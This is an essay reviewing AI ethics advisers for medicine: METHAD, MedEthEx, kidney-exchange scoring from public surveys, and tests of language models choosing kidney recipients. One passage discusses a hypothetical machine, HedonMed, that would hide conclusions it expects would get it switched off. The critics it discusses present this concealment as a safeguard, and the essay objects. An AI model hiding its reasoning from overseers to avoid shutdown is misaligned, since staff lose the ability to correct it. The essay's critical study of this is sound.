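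A third of 69 is 23, so 75 per cent means roughly 17 of the 23 test cases. The result is respectable for a small network, but hard to interpret. A program that approved every intervention would also match some of the labels, and Meier and colleagues do not say how many. They also added copies of cases to the data, each with one value changed, to teach METHAD which features matter. If copies of the same case were in both the training and test data, the test would have been easier than it looks, and the team does not explain whether it prevented this.

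Agreement and average difference can also give conflicting results. An output of 0.45 counts as wrong if the label is 0.6, a difference of 0.15, while 0.55 counts as right if the label is 1, a difference of 0.45. A doctor would want to know the output behind a recommendation, and METHAD helps by showing it as a number.

### The competent patient whom METHAD would have treated by force

Early versions of METHAD made one worrying mistake when a fully competent patient refused a very beneficial treatment, as when a Jehovah's Witness refuses blood. Their support for treating the patient anyway was 0.3 to 0.6 above the label. If the label was 0, an error in the upper part of that range would have led METHAD to recommend treating the patient by force.

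Meier and colleagues trace the mistake to the training cases. In many of them, a good chance of a much longer life with few side effects went with a strong recommendation to treat. The program learned that association well but had too few examples in which the patient's choice outweighed it. Adding variations in which autonomy decided the outcome reduced the error, though the team does not report by how much. In their example of the revised program, support for treatment rises sharply as the program takes the medical benefits into account, then falls as it factors in the patient's competent refusal.

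The network's structure allows a competent refusal to outweigh all the medical benefits together. Every node has a value between 0 and 1, so a large enough weight on the refusal is sufficient. But nothing in the search favored such a weight until it was run on cases that required one.

METHAD could not find the mistake on its own. The ethicists already knew that a competent patient may refuse blood, saw that the program's answer conflicted with this, and added examples until the answer changed. In a dilemma where nobody knew the answer, they could not have told whether such a conflict was a mistake or an insight. However, this is how Rawls's method is supposed to work, with a general pattern being revised when it conflicts with a firm judgment about a case. The ethicists made that revision after the program's output showed them the conflict.

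### Could a program improve on its teachers?

Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) argue in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making* that METHAD could at best match the committees whose verdicts it learns. They contrast it with programs that detect lung cancer, which can outperform radiologists because their training includes early scans on which radiologists missed a cancer that later tests confirmed. No comparable evidence ever confirms that a committee was wrong to stop treatment.

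A program could avoid some of the failings of any one ethics committee by combining the verdicts of many. Mistakes made because a meeting ran late or one member was persuasive will tend to cancel out over hundreds of cases, but combining verdicts would preserve a bias that all the committees share, such as undervaluing the lives of disabled patients. Even a program that is no better than a committee could be useful at three in the morning, when no committee is available.

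Demaree-Cotton and colleagues also think the training cases are too obvious. A temporarily unconscious adult should fairly clearly undergo difficult surgery that will very probably save his life. It is much less clear whether a child should endure three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life, a question they raise in connection with Charlie Gard, whose treatment was publicly disputed in Britain. Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows whether the trade-offs people accept in easier cases apply to such a child, and a program that extends them to him assumes that they do.

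They suggest in reply that METHAD need not give a single verdict in cases like this. It could show that treatment should stop on one set of weights and continue on another, so people who disagree can see exactly where they differ. They also expect it to help committees explain their decisions. A committee that rejects METHAD's advice can see how much weight the program gave to beneficence and say why this patient's case calls for more. This seems a more realistic benefit than better verdicts, although a result produced by 54 interacting connections can't always be explained in a sentence.

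### What people decide before the program starts

Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, object that METHAD's inputs are partly subjective, so its advice will depend on who enters them. Its users must put a number on a patient's future quality of life and judge how well his daughter knows his wishes. MedEthEx shows the same weakness more clearly. When two nurses disagree about the man's refusal, most of their moral disagreement is about which number to enter. If one considers the refusal fully autonomous and the other does not, the first will enter +2 and the second +1, and the program will give them opposite recommendations.

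MedEthEx's interface converts answers to questions about the patient into duty levels, using knowledge that ethicists supplied. METHAD's designers invite the patient to help fill in the form, which is sensible because people without a disability often underestimate the quality of life of those who have one. Meier and colleagues admit that a factor missing from the form can distort the result. If the form left out loss of quality of life, the program would learn to recommend extending life by a year whenever the patient consented, even if that year would be excruciatingly painful.

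A program that could read a case description would not limit users to twenty questions. Meier later compared METHAD with ChatGPT in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*. Both approach dilemmas through the four principles, but they differ in the form of their inputs and outputs, how interpretable they are, and the mistakes they make. He concludes that an ideal adviser would combine features of both.

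### Leaving out justice

METHAD uses three of the four principles. Meier and colleagues left out justice because there is no agreement on how to distribute medical resources fairly. Britain's health service tries to get the most benefit from its budget, while the American system has traditionally left people to secure their own care. Choosing either approach would have meant taking a political position, so METHAD advises on one patient at a time and leaves questions of cost and competition to the user.

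Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Justice*, reject this as avoiding the issue. They argue that an algorithm that ignores justice is unethical, because social and economic circumstances are tied to every other factor in a medical decision. They want the people affected by the decisions to supply the data. Their own work is on software that helps committees decide who may use genetic data. The software applies standard terms to every request, which makes decisions more consistent and easier to appeal.

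Their example shows that a program can help with fair procedure, but not how to decide which outcome is fair when a ward has one bed and two patients. Disagreement over that question deterred Meier and colleagues from including justice. But an adviser that leaves justice out and considers only the patient in front of it will tend to favour treatments that help that patient a little and leave others much worse off, unless its user corrects for this. Programs that allocate kidneys have to compare patients with one another.

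### Which moral theory to program

Meier and colleagues chose principlism partly because it offers the same few considerations in every kind of case, and these are fairly easy to turn into numbers. They accept that other approaches, such as reasoning from exemplary cases or from a patient's life story, may suit some problems better. Anyone who doubts principlism has reason to doubt METHAD even when its answers match the ethicists' verdicts.

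Coin and Dubljević want a different structure. They think METHAD is biased towards intervention, in part because its output has no neutral midpoint. This objection to the threshold is weak, since few outputs will be exactly 0.5, but a range of outputs that counted as undecided would be useful. Their better argument is that METHAD evaluates outcomes twice, as benefits and as harms, while giving a much smaller role to duties and character.

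Their rival, the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, gives separate scores to the person acting or affected, the act and its results, with 0 for anything unknown. The judgment is positive if all three scores are positive and negative if all three are negative. They imagine a rescue robot that finds two people in a collapsed building, one conscious with a trapped leg and the other unconscious with a head wound. The robot must decide whether to amputate, whether to wait for consent, and whether to search for others before carrying these two out.

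The example also shows the model's limits. Coin and Dubljević would at first let machines act on the model only when all three scores agree, but the robot's choices are hard because the scores differ. Asking whether one casualty deserves rescue more than another also conflicts with the ordinary medical rule that doctors treat the injured regardless of merit. The proposal has the advantage of being cautious, and Coin and Dubljević plan to test it on several groups of people and in more than one language before anyone relies on it.

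*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* discusses EthEl, a robot the Andersons designed to remind an elderly patient to take her medication and to alert someone if she keeps refusing. EthEl uses the same duties as MedEthEx and never overrides a fully autonomous refusal. The paper argues that this approach gives too much authority to experts' intuitions. It proposes a more radical alternative, an imaginary successor called HedonMed, whose only duty is to secure enough happiness for everyone affected. HedonMed would begin with the experts' values but could abandon them as it learned what makes people's lives go well. When it lacked the time or information to calculate, it would fall back on ordinary moral rules.

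HedonMed would give weight to autonomy because people are happier when they control their own lives, but in rare cases it would override a patient for the sake of welfare. Whether it would accept the refusal of the man with the infection therefore depends on how much his religion contributes to his happiness. In a note, the critics decline to address the hardest part of his case, which is how far such a machine must respect patients' religious views.

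A hospital should worry more that HedonMed could conceal its conclusions. If it calculated that a decision was right, but also that people would find the decision so inhumane that they would switch the machine off, it would have a decisive reason not to announce it. Staff therefore could not tell from HedonMed's recommendations what it had concluded, and so could not correct it as Meier and colleagues corrected METHAD. The critics present this concealment as a safeguard.

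The critics of the Andersons' method are right that a program that learns from experts' intuitions will systematise any mistakes in them. But a program that departs from those intuitions needs some other evidence that it is right, and a utilitarian calculation is evidence only to people who are already utilitarians. Verdicts shared by ethicists of different schools at least count as evidence to people in more than one school.

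### Weighing the facts instead of the principles

Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, try to avoid ranking the principles in advance. People write the program's rules, and it learns nothing from verdicts. Each principle serves as an assumption from which the program can build an argument, and only the facts have weights.

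Their example is a care robot whose patient refuses medication. The refusal and the principle of respect for autonomy support withholding the drug, while the risk to his health and the principle of beneficence support giving it. Because these arguments conflict, the program presents two internally consistent positions, one for each principle. If the patient had not refused, it would find a single position that satisfies both principles.

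An argument is only as strong as the lowest-weighted fact it uses. Baldi and colleagues suppose that the patient is seriously ill and has reduced mental capacity, and they give the risk a weight of 0.7 and his reluctance 0.9. The case for giving the drug therefore has a strength of 0.7 and the case for withholding it 0.9, so the program slightly favours withholding. It can also show a position that keeps both principles despite the conflict, with a score of 0.7 for the inconsistency users would have to tolerate. Baldi and colleagues want the program to clarify the dilemma and leave the choice to a person.

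This still weighs the principles. Comparing 0.7 of risk with 0.9 of reluctance treats a unit of each as equally important, and so in effect gives beneficence and autonomy equal weight. Someone who thought autonomy mattered twice as much could express that only by changing the numbers that describe the facts.

The example also treats a strong refusal as if it were autonomous. The patient's reduced capacity affects how much danger he is in, but it does not lessen the weight given to his refusal. MedEthEx would code the same refusal as less than fully autonomous and, given the danger, recommend trying again.

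Baldi and colleagues illustrate their system with assumed values rather than comparing its advice with ethicists' verdicts, and the result depends heavily on those values. Earlier in the same article, they put the risk at 95 per cent for a patient with the same severity of illness and the same reduced capacity. With 0.95 instead of 0.7, the program would favour giving him the drug.

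## Programs that learn priorities from people's choices

MedEthEx learned from four cases and METHAD from 69, because ethicists' verdicts are scarce. Members of the public, however, can supply thousands of choices in an afternoon. If researchers ask enough people which of two patients should be treated, they can work out how much weight those people give each feature of a patient. Researchers have used this method, called preference elicitation, to address how to choose between patients when there isn't enough treatment for everyone, a problem METHAD's designers left out.

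### Why a kidney exchange has to break ties

Many patients who need a kidney have a relative who is willing to donate but isn't compatible. A kidney exchange lets such pairs trade. If a woman's husband can donate to a stranger, and the stranger's sister can donate to the woman, both patients get a kidney. Surgeons do all the operations in a trade at the same time, so that no donor can back out once their own relative has been treated. Trades can also involve three or four pairs, and a donor who isn't paired with a patient can start a chain. A large pool has too many combinations to search by hand, so exchanges in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use algorithms.

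Kidney exchanges aim to arrange as many transplants as possible, but several sets of trades often give the same number. Suppose two patients with blood type B each have a donor of type A, and one patient with type A has a donor of type B. The type A patient's pair can trade with only one of the other pairs, and two people get kidneys either way. A standard program picks between the type B patients according to incidental details of its code. Many exchanges also use weights, which committees often set ad hoc. The American weights, for example, have taken account of which hospital registered the pair.

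So the program already ranks one type B patient above the other for no moral reason. In *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tried to supply a moral reason by surveying the public. They had presented the same survey and scores at a conference in 2018.

### The two surveys

Their first survey asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to name four patient features that a kidney policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not. Respondents named age 80 times as a feature that should count and 10 times as one that should not. They named health problems that people are thought to control, such as those due to diet or drug use, 53 and 5 times, and other health problems 44 and 9 times. Whether the patient had dependents was fourth, with 18 and 5, and the team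 kept only the top three.

These counts partly reflect what came to mind as people answered. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its total. Only nine answers listed a criminal record as a factor that should count, but Freedman and colleagues suspect that many more people would have agreed if asked directly.

For the second survey, the team gave each feature two versions. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. That makes eight possible patients and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people each judged every pair, making 8,092 choices in all. They took seven minutes on average, or at most 15 seconds a choice.

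| Age | Drinking | Skin cancer | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | No | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | In remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | No | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | No | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | In remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | In remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Heavy | No | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Heavy | In remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

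Participants penalized patients more for heavy drinking than for cancer, although few of them can have known much about the prognosis for either.

### From choices to scores

The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest between two players. Every player *i* has a score *p*ᵢ, and the probability that *i* beats *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

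Freedman and colleagues illustrate the model with three patients, *a*, *b* and *c*, and 100 people judging each pair. Suppose 63 people choose *a* over *b*, 72 choose *a* over *c*, and 58 choose *b* over *c*. Only the ratios between scores matter, so *a* can be given a score of 1. The best fit then gives *b* a score of 0.57 and *c* a score of 0.40. With these scores, the model predicts that *a* beats *b* 64 per cent of the time (1 divided by 1.57), *a* beats *c* 71 per cent and *b* beats *c* 59 per cent. Each prediction is off by one percentage point because two adjustable numbers cannot fit three percentages exactly.

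A score measures how widely people agree, not how much they think is at stake. The top patient in the survey scores more than four times as much as the second, which means about 81 per cent of people would choose her over the second. Freedman and colleagues point out that this does not mean saving her is four times as important. If every participant had very slightly preferred a patient who drank once a month to one who drank twice a month, the score of the patient who drank twice a month would have fallen towards zero.

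The team also fitted a simpler version in which each feature has the same effect on every patient. Being 70 divides a patient's score by about 11, heavy drinking by about 7.6 and cancer by about 3.4. (The published table seems to print these scores in the wrong rows. A young heavy drinker with cancer should score 0.038, the product of the scores for drinking alone and cancer alone, but the table gives that score to the healthy 70-year-old.) When the team scored the eight patients separately, as in the table above, heavy drinking divided the score by between 6 and 10, depending on the patient's other features. Some of that variation may be noise, but a particularist like Dancy would have expected it.

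### Putting the scores into the algorithm

The adapted algorithm runs twice. The first run uses only medical compatibility to find the largest possible number of transplants, say 40. The second run compares the sets of trades that achieve 40 and chooses the one whose patients have the highest total score. The public's weights therefore only break ties between sets that achieve the maximum number of transplants.

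Freedman and colleagues restricted the scores in this way because the survey had no questions about whether two patients of one kind should come before three of another. A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks has a score of 1, and the other seven kinds of patient have scores that add up to 0.48. Without the restriction, an algorithm that maximised the total score would give her a kidney even if seven other patients, one of each other kind, went without as a result, which hardly anyone who took the survey would have wanted.

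The team then simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times with each algorithm, in a pool designed to resemble the American one. Half of the proposed matches failed, as many real ones do when a surgeon rejects the organ or a late test shows that donor and patient are incompatible. Both algorithms matched about 62 per cent of pairs overall. The standard algorithm matched every kind of patient at about that rate, but the adapted one matched the highest-scoring patients nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring ones. It matched the three kinds of patient at the top of the table much more often than the standard algorithm did, and the three at the bottom less often.

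Almost all of the change fell on pairs that are hard to match because of their blood types. A patient with type O blood can accept a kidney only from a type O donor, and a donor with type AB blood can give only to a type AB patient. Pairs with either problem compete for few opportunities, so tie-breaks decide which of them are matched. Other pairs did about equally well under both algorithms. The public's view of a 70-year-old heavy drinker with type AB blood could therefore have had little effect on his chance of a transplant through exchange, while the same man with type O blood would have lost a good part of that chance.

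### Order and size

The exact scores mattered very little. Freedman and colleagues replaced them with numbers in the same order, falling in steps of 0.001 from 1 for the top patient to 0.993 for the bottom one. The algorithm matched each kind of patient at almost the same rate as before. Other sets of numbers in the same order also made little difference.

The sizes of the scores can matter when a choice involves several patients. Suppose one set of trades saves the top and bottom patients in the table, and another saves the second and third. The first set has the higher total with the original scores, 1.003 to 0.339, but the lower total with the evenly spaced ones, 1.993 to 1.997. Most ties, though, are presumably between one patient and another, where only the order of the scores matters, which would explain the result.

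A kidney exchange may therefore work even if people's moral weights can't be measured precisely. This doesn't carry over to decisions that weigh a large amount of one good against a small amount of another, such as whether to press the man with the infection to reconsider.

Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their scores in a real exchange. Their participants, recruited online, may not represent the public. The study also included only two ages, which is too few, and did not consult patients, donors or surgeons. The researchers offer it as proof that using such scores is technically possible.

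### From raw opinion to corrected opinion

A larger objection is that the public may be wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe a longer procedure meant to address this. Sinnott-Armstrong developed it further with two other members of the kidney team, Jana Schaich Borg and Vincent Conitzer, in their book *Moral AI*. In this procedure, researchers survey people's moral views, find out how they weigh different considerations against each other, correct the results for ignorance and bias, combine individual views into a group view, and build a model of the decision.

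Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg begin with a transplant surgeon who was woken at three in the morning and had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get a dead donor's kidney. He was groggy, he couldn't review the charts, and he presumably liked some patients more than others. Ethics committees have more time, but often not enough to let everyone speak, and some members are heard more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want a program to predict what people would say if they didn't have these problems.

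To avoid imposing their own moral theory, the researchers first survey the public, doctors and hospital administrators about which features should and should not count. They then remove duplicates, clarify vague answers and add features that ethicists have proposed, since people answering a short survey will forget some. Because this editing could reintroduce the researchers' opinions, new participants check the edited list. In early results, the vast majority agreed that race, gender, religion, wealth and political beliefs should not affect who gets a kidney. Almost all thought that urgency, waiting time and the chance of success should. Participants disagreed about whether mental health, criminal records and dependents should count.

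In the weighing step, researchers ask participants to choose between patients whose features conflict, because people are better at saying which features matter than how much they matter. For example, one patient might have waited longer while the other has more children. On the team's website, participants may also flip a coin, which helps show which differences they consider too small to matter. But a coin flip could mean that the participant thinks the patients are equal, doesn't know which to choose, or thinks the two are on a par in Chang's sense.

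Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg do not expect a simple weight for each feature to be enough. Having five dependent children may count in a patient's favour, but not if he has been convicted of abusing them. They hope machine learning will find such interactions. Like METHAD, their program would start from features that people recognise as reasons, which also reduces the data it needs.

The most ambitious step is to correct people's judgments for ignorance, confusion and bias. This draws on a tradition in moral philosophy of asking what an ideal observer, who is informed, rational and impartial, would disapprove of. It also draws on the argument of Thurgood Marshall, the American Supreme Court justice, that people would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. To correct for ignorance, researchers give some participants more information than others and measure how their answers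 differ. To correct for confusion, they vary the number of features and see whether a feature that matters a lot when participants see nine still does when they see three. To reduce bias, they leave out features such as race. They then check whether black and white patients who are otherwise alike have the same chance of getting a kidney, because other features, such as postcode, can stand in for race.

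Some of these corrections are easier to justify than others. If participants say that race should not count but it influences their choices, removing that influence applies their own standard. Confusion is harder to identify. A feature that affects a participant's choices only when eight others are present may have confused the participant, or it may really matter only in that context, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit. Calling the pattern a mistake therefore requires a moral judgment about the case.

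The last steps combine the models of individual people into a model of the group. The Bradley-Terry scores pool everyone's choices from the start, so they can describe a compromise that no participant holds. Keeping a separate model of each person preserves the disagreement and lets a doctor see how many people would differ from her, and why. But different ways of combining the separate models can give different answers. Suppose a third of people rank three patients A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Majority voting produces no winner, and the Bradley-Terry model would give all three patients the same score.

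### People who change their answers

These programs assume that people have moral weights to find. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler and colleagues (2024) asked people who should get a kidney, repeating the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On average, participants changed their answers to controversial cases about 10 to 18 per cent of the time. They changed their answers more often on cases they found difficult and took longer to decide. Much of the best evidence against this research programme therefore comes from people who work on it, since the team included Schaich Borg, Conitzer and Sinnott-Armstrong.

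Instability of this size does not reverse a group's ranking if people on both sides answer against their own view equally often. Suppose 80 per cent of people favour one patient, and everyone answers against their own view 15 per cent of the time. The survey will find 71 per cent in favour. The ratio between the patients' scores falls from 4 to about 2.4, but their order, which is what mattered in the kidney simulations, stays the same.

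Changes in people's answers matter much more to a model of one person. If a program learns from a surgeon's answers to a few hundred cases, and she would answer some of the hardest differently next week, it may learn her mood at the time. She may also come to a better view after thinking about a case for two weeks, and a program that averages her answers will mix that view with the one she has given up.

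Averaging also fails when the form of the question pushes everyone in the same direction. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* found that people's ethical ranking of treatments can reverse depending on how researchers ask for it. When people compared options side by side, or adjusted one option until it matched another, they relied more on numbers they could easily evaluate. When they chose, or rated each option separately, qualitative information counted for more. The study's conclusion is that people construct at least some moral judgments on the spot. In a kidney survey that asks for choices, heavy drinking might therefore count for more than it would if people had to say how many years of life expectancy would make up for it. Asking in several ways would reveal the problem, but somebody would still have to decide which answer to believe.

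For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty people about the reasoning behind their choices of who should receive a kidney. Participants differed in how much they valued the same features and in how they made their decisions. Some used rules of thumb to simplify complicated comparisons. Participants could change their minds, and sometimes they had little confidence in their answers because the case lacked information they wanted.

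Researchers usually fit such choices with simple models that add up weighted features, and these models can miss these differences in method. For example, a participant might consider dependents only when two patients' life expectancies are within ten years of each other. No fixed weight on dependents would describe her choices, since the weight would have to be zero in some cases and substantial in others. A program that learns branching rules could describe them if it had enough examples. It still could not show that she had wanted to ask whether the children had another parent, because the survey only let her pick one of two options.

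### Preferences and reasons

Lars Lindblom and Erik Gustavsson, philosophers at Linköping University in Sweden, think the programme starts from the wrong kind of data. In *Computer programs for moral advice*, they summarise three objections to the book's approach from their 2026 paper, *Moral AI in Medical Decision Making*. But they call the approach highly plausible and want to improve it.

They begin by distinguishing preferences from reasons, and hold that a moral adviser should learn from information about reasons. The kidney survey shows why this might matter. One person chooses the 30-year-old because she has more years to gain, another because the 70-year-old has already had a long life, and a third because he finds old people tiresome. All three choices add the same amount to the 30-year-old's score. If she had a fatal illness and only two years to live, the first person would switch,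 but the second might not. The third person's choice should not have counted in the first place. A program trained only on their choices could not determine which of them to follow.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a related argument about AI in general, that preferences don't capture the meaning of the values behind them. Someone who passes over the heavy drinker may think him reckless, weak or unlucky, and the choice doesn't show which of these moral assessments they made.

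The programme begins with a survey that asks people which features morally ought to count, rather than whom they would like to save. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg hope that the features in a person's model will correspond to her reasons, so that the model shows why she made a decision as well as what she decided. They also propose varying age and life expectancy independently to test whether people use age only as a stand-in for life expectancy. This would distinguish people who care about how many years a patient could gain from people who think the old have already had their fair share of life.

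Experiments of this kind can establish which reasons people act on, but not whether those reasons are good ones, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg agree that no mere survey could. The difference would matter to Tom, an imagined patient in *Justifiability and AI* who demands a justification after an algorithm places him low in the queue for a kidney. Some software can explain a decision afterwards by building a rough approximation of the algorithm, but the article argues that this gives Tom neither the actual reason for the decision nor a good moral reason for it. If the algorithm were a short list of weights, a clerk could truthfully tell Tom that his drinking put him below the others. Tom might answer that his drinking should not count, and the clerk could say that most people in a survey thought it should. That would be a fair reply if Tom had accused the hospital of imposing its own values,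 but it doesn't show that his drinking should count.

Training programs on people's reasons would also be difficult, because people are often poor at explaining their judgments. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to compare the reasons people give with the factors that actually influence their choices. If a participant cites life expectancy but always favours the patient without a criminal record, someone has to decide whether to rely on her explanation or her choices. It is probably best to collect both explanations and choices.

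### Ranking and deliberation

Lindblom and Gustavsson also distinguish ranking from deliberation. Preference elicitation uses people's rankings, but they think AI could draw on richer deliberation and information. When people deliberate, they ask for facts, hear objections, and sometimes notice that the question is badly framed. A committee discussing two patients might discover that one of them could safely wait a month. A ranking of the two would not show this, however carefully it was weighted, and participants who spend 15 seconds on a pair are unlikely to discover it.

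Defenders of the programme can point to the correction step, which is meant to show what people would think after learning more and clearing up their confusions. This would give the benefits of deliberation without the need for meetings, where dominant personalities can sway the group. It might work well for faults that researchers can anticipate. For example, if people give lower priority to patients whose cancer is in remission because they overestimate the danger, researchers can tell half of them the prognosis and compare the two groups' choices to measure the effect. But researchers can only vary the information they have thought of, and deliberation is useful partly because other participants think of different things.

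A simpler reply is to let people deliberate before surveying them. A panel of patients, donors and surgeons could spend a weekend questioning experts and arguing about alcohol, and then judge the 28 pairs. The Bradley-Terry model would process their choices as it did the original ones. Panels cost more than online surveys and would produce fewer choices, but far fewer than 8,092 might be enough if the goal is only to rank the eight profiles. This reply accepts the objection and changes only how the data are collected.

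Learning from people's choices does not enable a program to deliberate. The scores are fixed once the panel has made its choices, and like hand-written rules, they do not account for features that nobody thought to include.

### Prediction and judgment

Lindblom and Gustavsson warn that people who confuse predicting a judgment with making one will misinterpret the advice they get. It can be true that most people would give a kidney to patient A even if patient A should not get it. A program trained on people's choices can only support claims about what people would choose, but a tired surgeon who reads "Patient A" on a screen may well take it as a claim about who should get the kidney.

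Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept the distinction. They write that a program need not endorse or even understand the judgments it predicts, and that they do not aim to build one that tells people what is really moral. But they think the predictions are evidence. If informed, rational and impartial people would choose patient A, that is some reason to believe A should come first, just as a wise colleague's opinion would be. The surgeon still decides, but she has a reason to reconsider if the prediction differs from her own judgment, and she can be more confident if the two match.

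How much more confident the surgeon should be when the program agrees with her depends on whose judgments it learned from. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg imagine a program that has learned from her own verdicts in hundreds of earlier cases. If it agrees with her, she learns that tiredness has not changed her decision tonight. She learns very little about whether her usual view is right, because the program will share any of her biases that the corrections have missed. A program trained on other people's judgments would give her a more independent opinion, but if it disagreed with her, the reason might only be that the public knows less than she does about cancer in remission.

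Erik Gustavsson's staff page at Linköping University lists a second 2026 article by the two philosophers, *Substantialism or agnosticism in Moral AI*, which replies to Sinnott-Armstrong, Schaich Borg and Conitzer. Agnosticism about moral theory is one of the programme's attractions, since people who disagree about theory can all take part in a survey. But it also means that a prediction of people's choices is not by itself a moral judgment. Someone who concludes that patient A should get the kidney because people would choose her must also assume that their choices should decide the matter.

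The surgeon can ask for herself whether the predicted preference is right. In a kidney exchange, no doctor reviews each tie and asks whether the public was right about this 70-year-old, so the predicted preference becomes the decision. The moral judgment has to come earlier, from the people who decide that the public's choices should break ties, which features those choices may depend on, and that no score may ever reduce the number of transplants. Freedman and colleagues made the last of these decisions themselves, and it protected more patients than any of the weights they measured.

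## How language models rank medical priorities

Freedman and colleagues knew which scores their kidney algorithm used because they had calculated those scores from 8,092 choices and entered them. A language model will also name a patient when asked who should get a kidney, but nobody gave it a score for a 70-year-old heavy drinker, so researchers have to infer its priorities from its answers.

### How training produces priorities

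A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. After each prediction, a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model, often many billions of them, to make the correct continuation more probable. Many of the documents express moral priorities. A textbook sentence that begins "If a competent adult refuses treatment, the doctor should" will probably continue with respecting the refusal, so a model that predicts it well has learned a pattern that favours autonomy. But the collection also contains sermons, court reports and angry comments about drinkers who receive liver transplants, which may favour other priorities. At this stage, the priority in a model's output depends largely on the text it is given to continue.

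Developers then train the model to produce some kinds of reply more often than others. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) names two leading methods, human feedback and Constitutional AI. With human feedback, people compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a separate program to score replies, usually with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that Freedman and colleagues used for patients. They then adjust the language model so that it gives high-scoring replies more often. In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, and a language model does much of the comparing by judging which reply fits them better.

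Suppose someone asks about the man who refuses his antibiotic. One reply advises the staff to accept his refusal and keep him comfortable, while another suggests hiding the drug in his food. Raters will presumably prefer the first. Training on that preference may also change what the model writes about blood transfusions, feeding tubes and teenagers who refuse vaccines, because the same numbers produce all its replies. Nobody decides how far the preference should extend, and a written principle such as "respect people's autonomy" doesn't settle it either, because it doesn't specify how to weigh autonomy against a life.

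People wrote a language model's training documents, rated its replies and chose its principles, but perhaps none of them ever held the resulting ranking. This possibility makes it hard to apply the claim that a program has only the ranking someone put into it.

### Inferring a ranking from answers

A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most probable piece. The same question can therefore get different answers, so researchers ask it many times and count how often each answer appears.

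In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compare these counts with the answers of many different people. They reason that a hospital would consult one system repeatedly, so the spread of its answers should match the public's. This comparison is a fair test of whether a model represents the public, but it doesn't test whether the model is more consistent than a person, because running one model 60 times is more like asking one person the same question 60 times, with no memory of earlier answers, than like asking many people.

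### Who gets the kidney

Dickerson and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three Gemini models (1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro), DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3. All nine date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released stronger models.

The first experiment used 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. The models generally agreed with most people in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but disagreed about dependents. People tended to favour the patient with more dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to favour the patient with fewer.

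The researchers then gave the models the 28 comparisons from the kidney survey, running each model 30 times. Every model agreed with the 289 human participants about which two kinds of patient came first and which two came last, but they differed about the rest. People gave age more weight than drinking, but not strict priority. They ranked a healthy young heavy drinker above a healthy old light drinker, but ranked the same old patient above a young heavy drinker who had had cancer. Four models gave one consideration strict priority, although nobody had programmed them to. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker.

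Some models ranked priorities differently depending on whether the questions were asked in the same conversation. The researchers normally asked all the questions in one conversation, as a person would experience them, and in that setup GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking ahead of age. When each question came in a fresh conversation, both models gave strict priority to age. In fresh conversations, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed no moral priority between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in equal health, because they chose whichever one the question called "Patient A".

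Other models were much steadier. In the 14-pair experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept all its preferences when the researchers used fresh conversations, shuffled the questions or swapped the patients' positions. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed 5 of its 14 preferences when they used fresh conversations, and 5 when they swapped the positions. Nearly all the changes in any model involved dependents, the feature on which the models had already disagreed.

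One apparent instability is probably a mistake in the results. For one pair, GPT-4o chose the lighter drinker in every run at a temperature of 1, but the heavier drinker in every run at 0. This is hard to believe, because at 0 the software picks the most probable answer, which should be the one it chose every time at 1. The answers to another pair reverse in the opposite direction, and several other models show the same two reversals, so the two pairs may have been swapped in the data.

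### Hard cases and coin flips

Dickerson and colleagues tested language models on cases from a study by Boerstler and colleagues, in which people had repeatedly answered the same questions about which patient should receive a kidney. When one patient was better on every feature, more than 90 per cent of people usually chose that patient, and so did the models. When the features conflicted, most models often favoured the patient whom most people had not chosen. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient would work afterwards, and less to obesity and how long the patient had waited.

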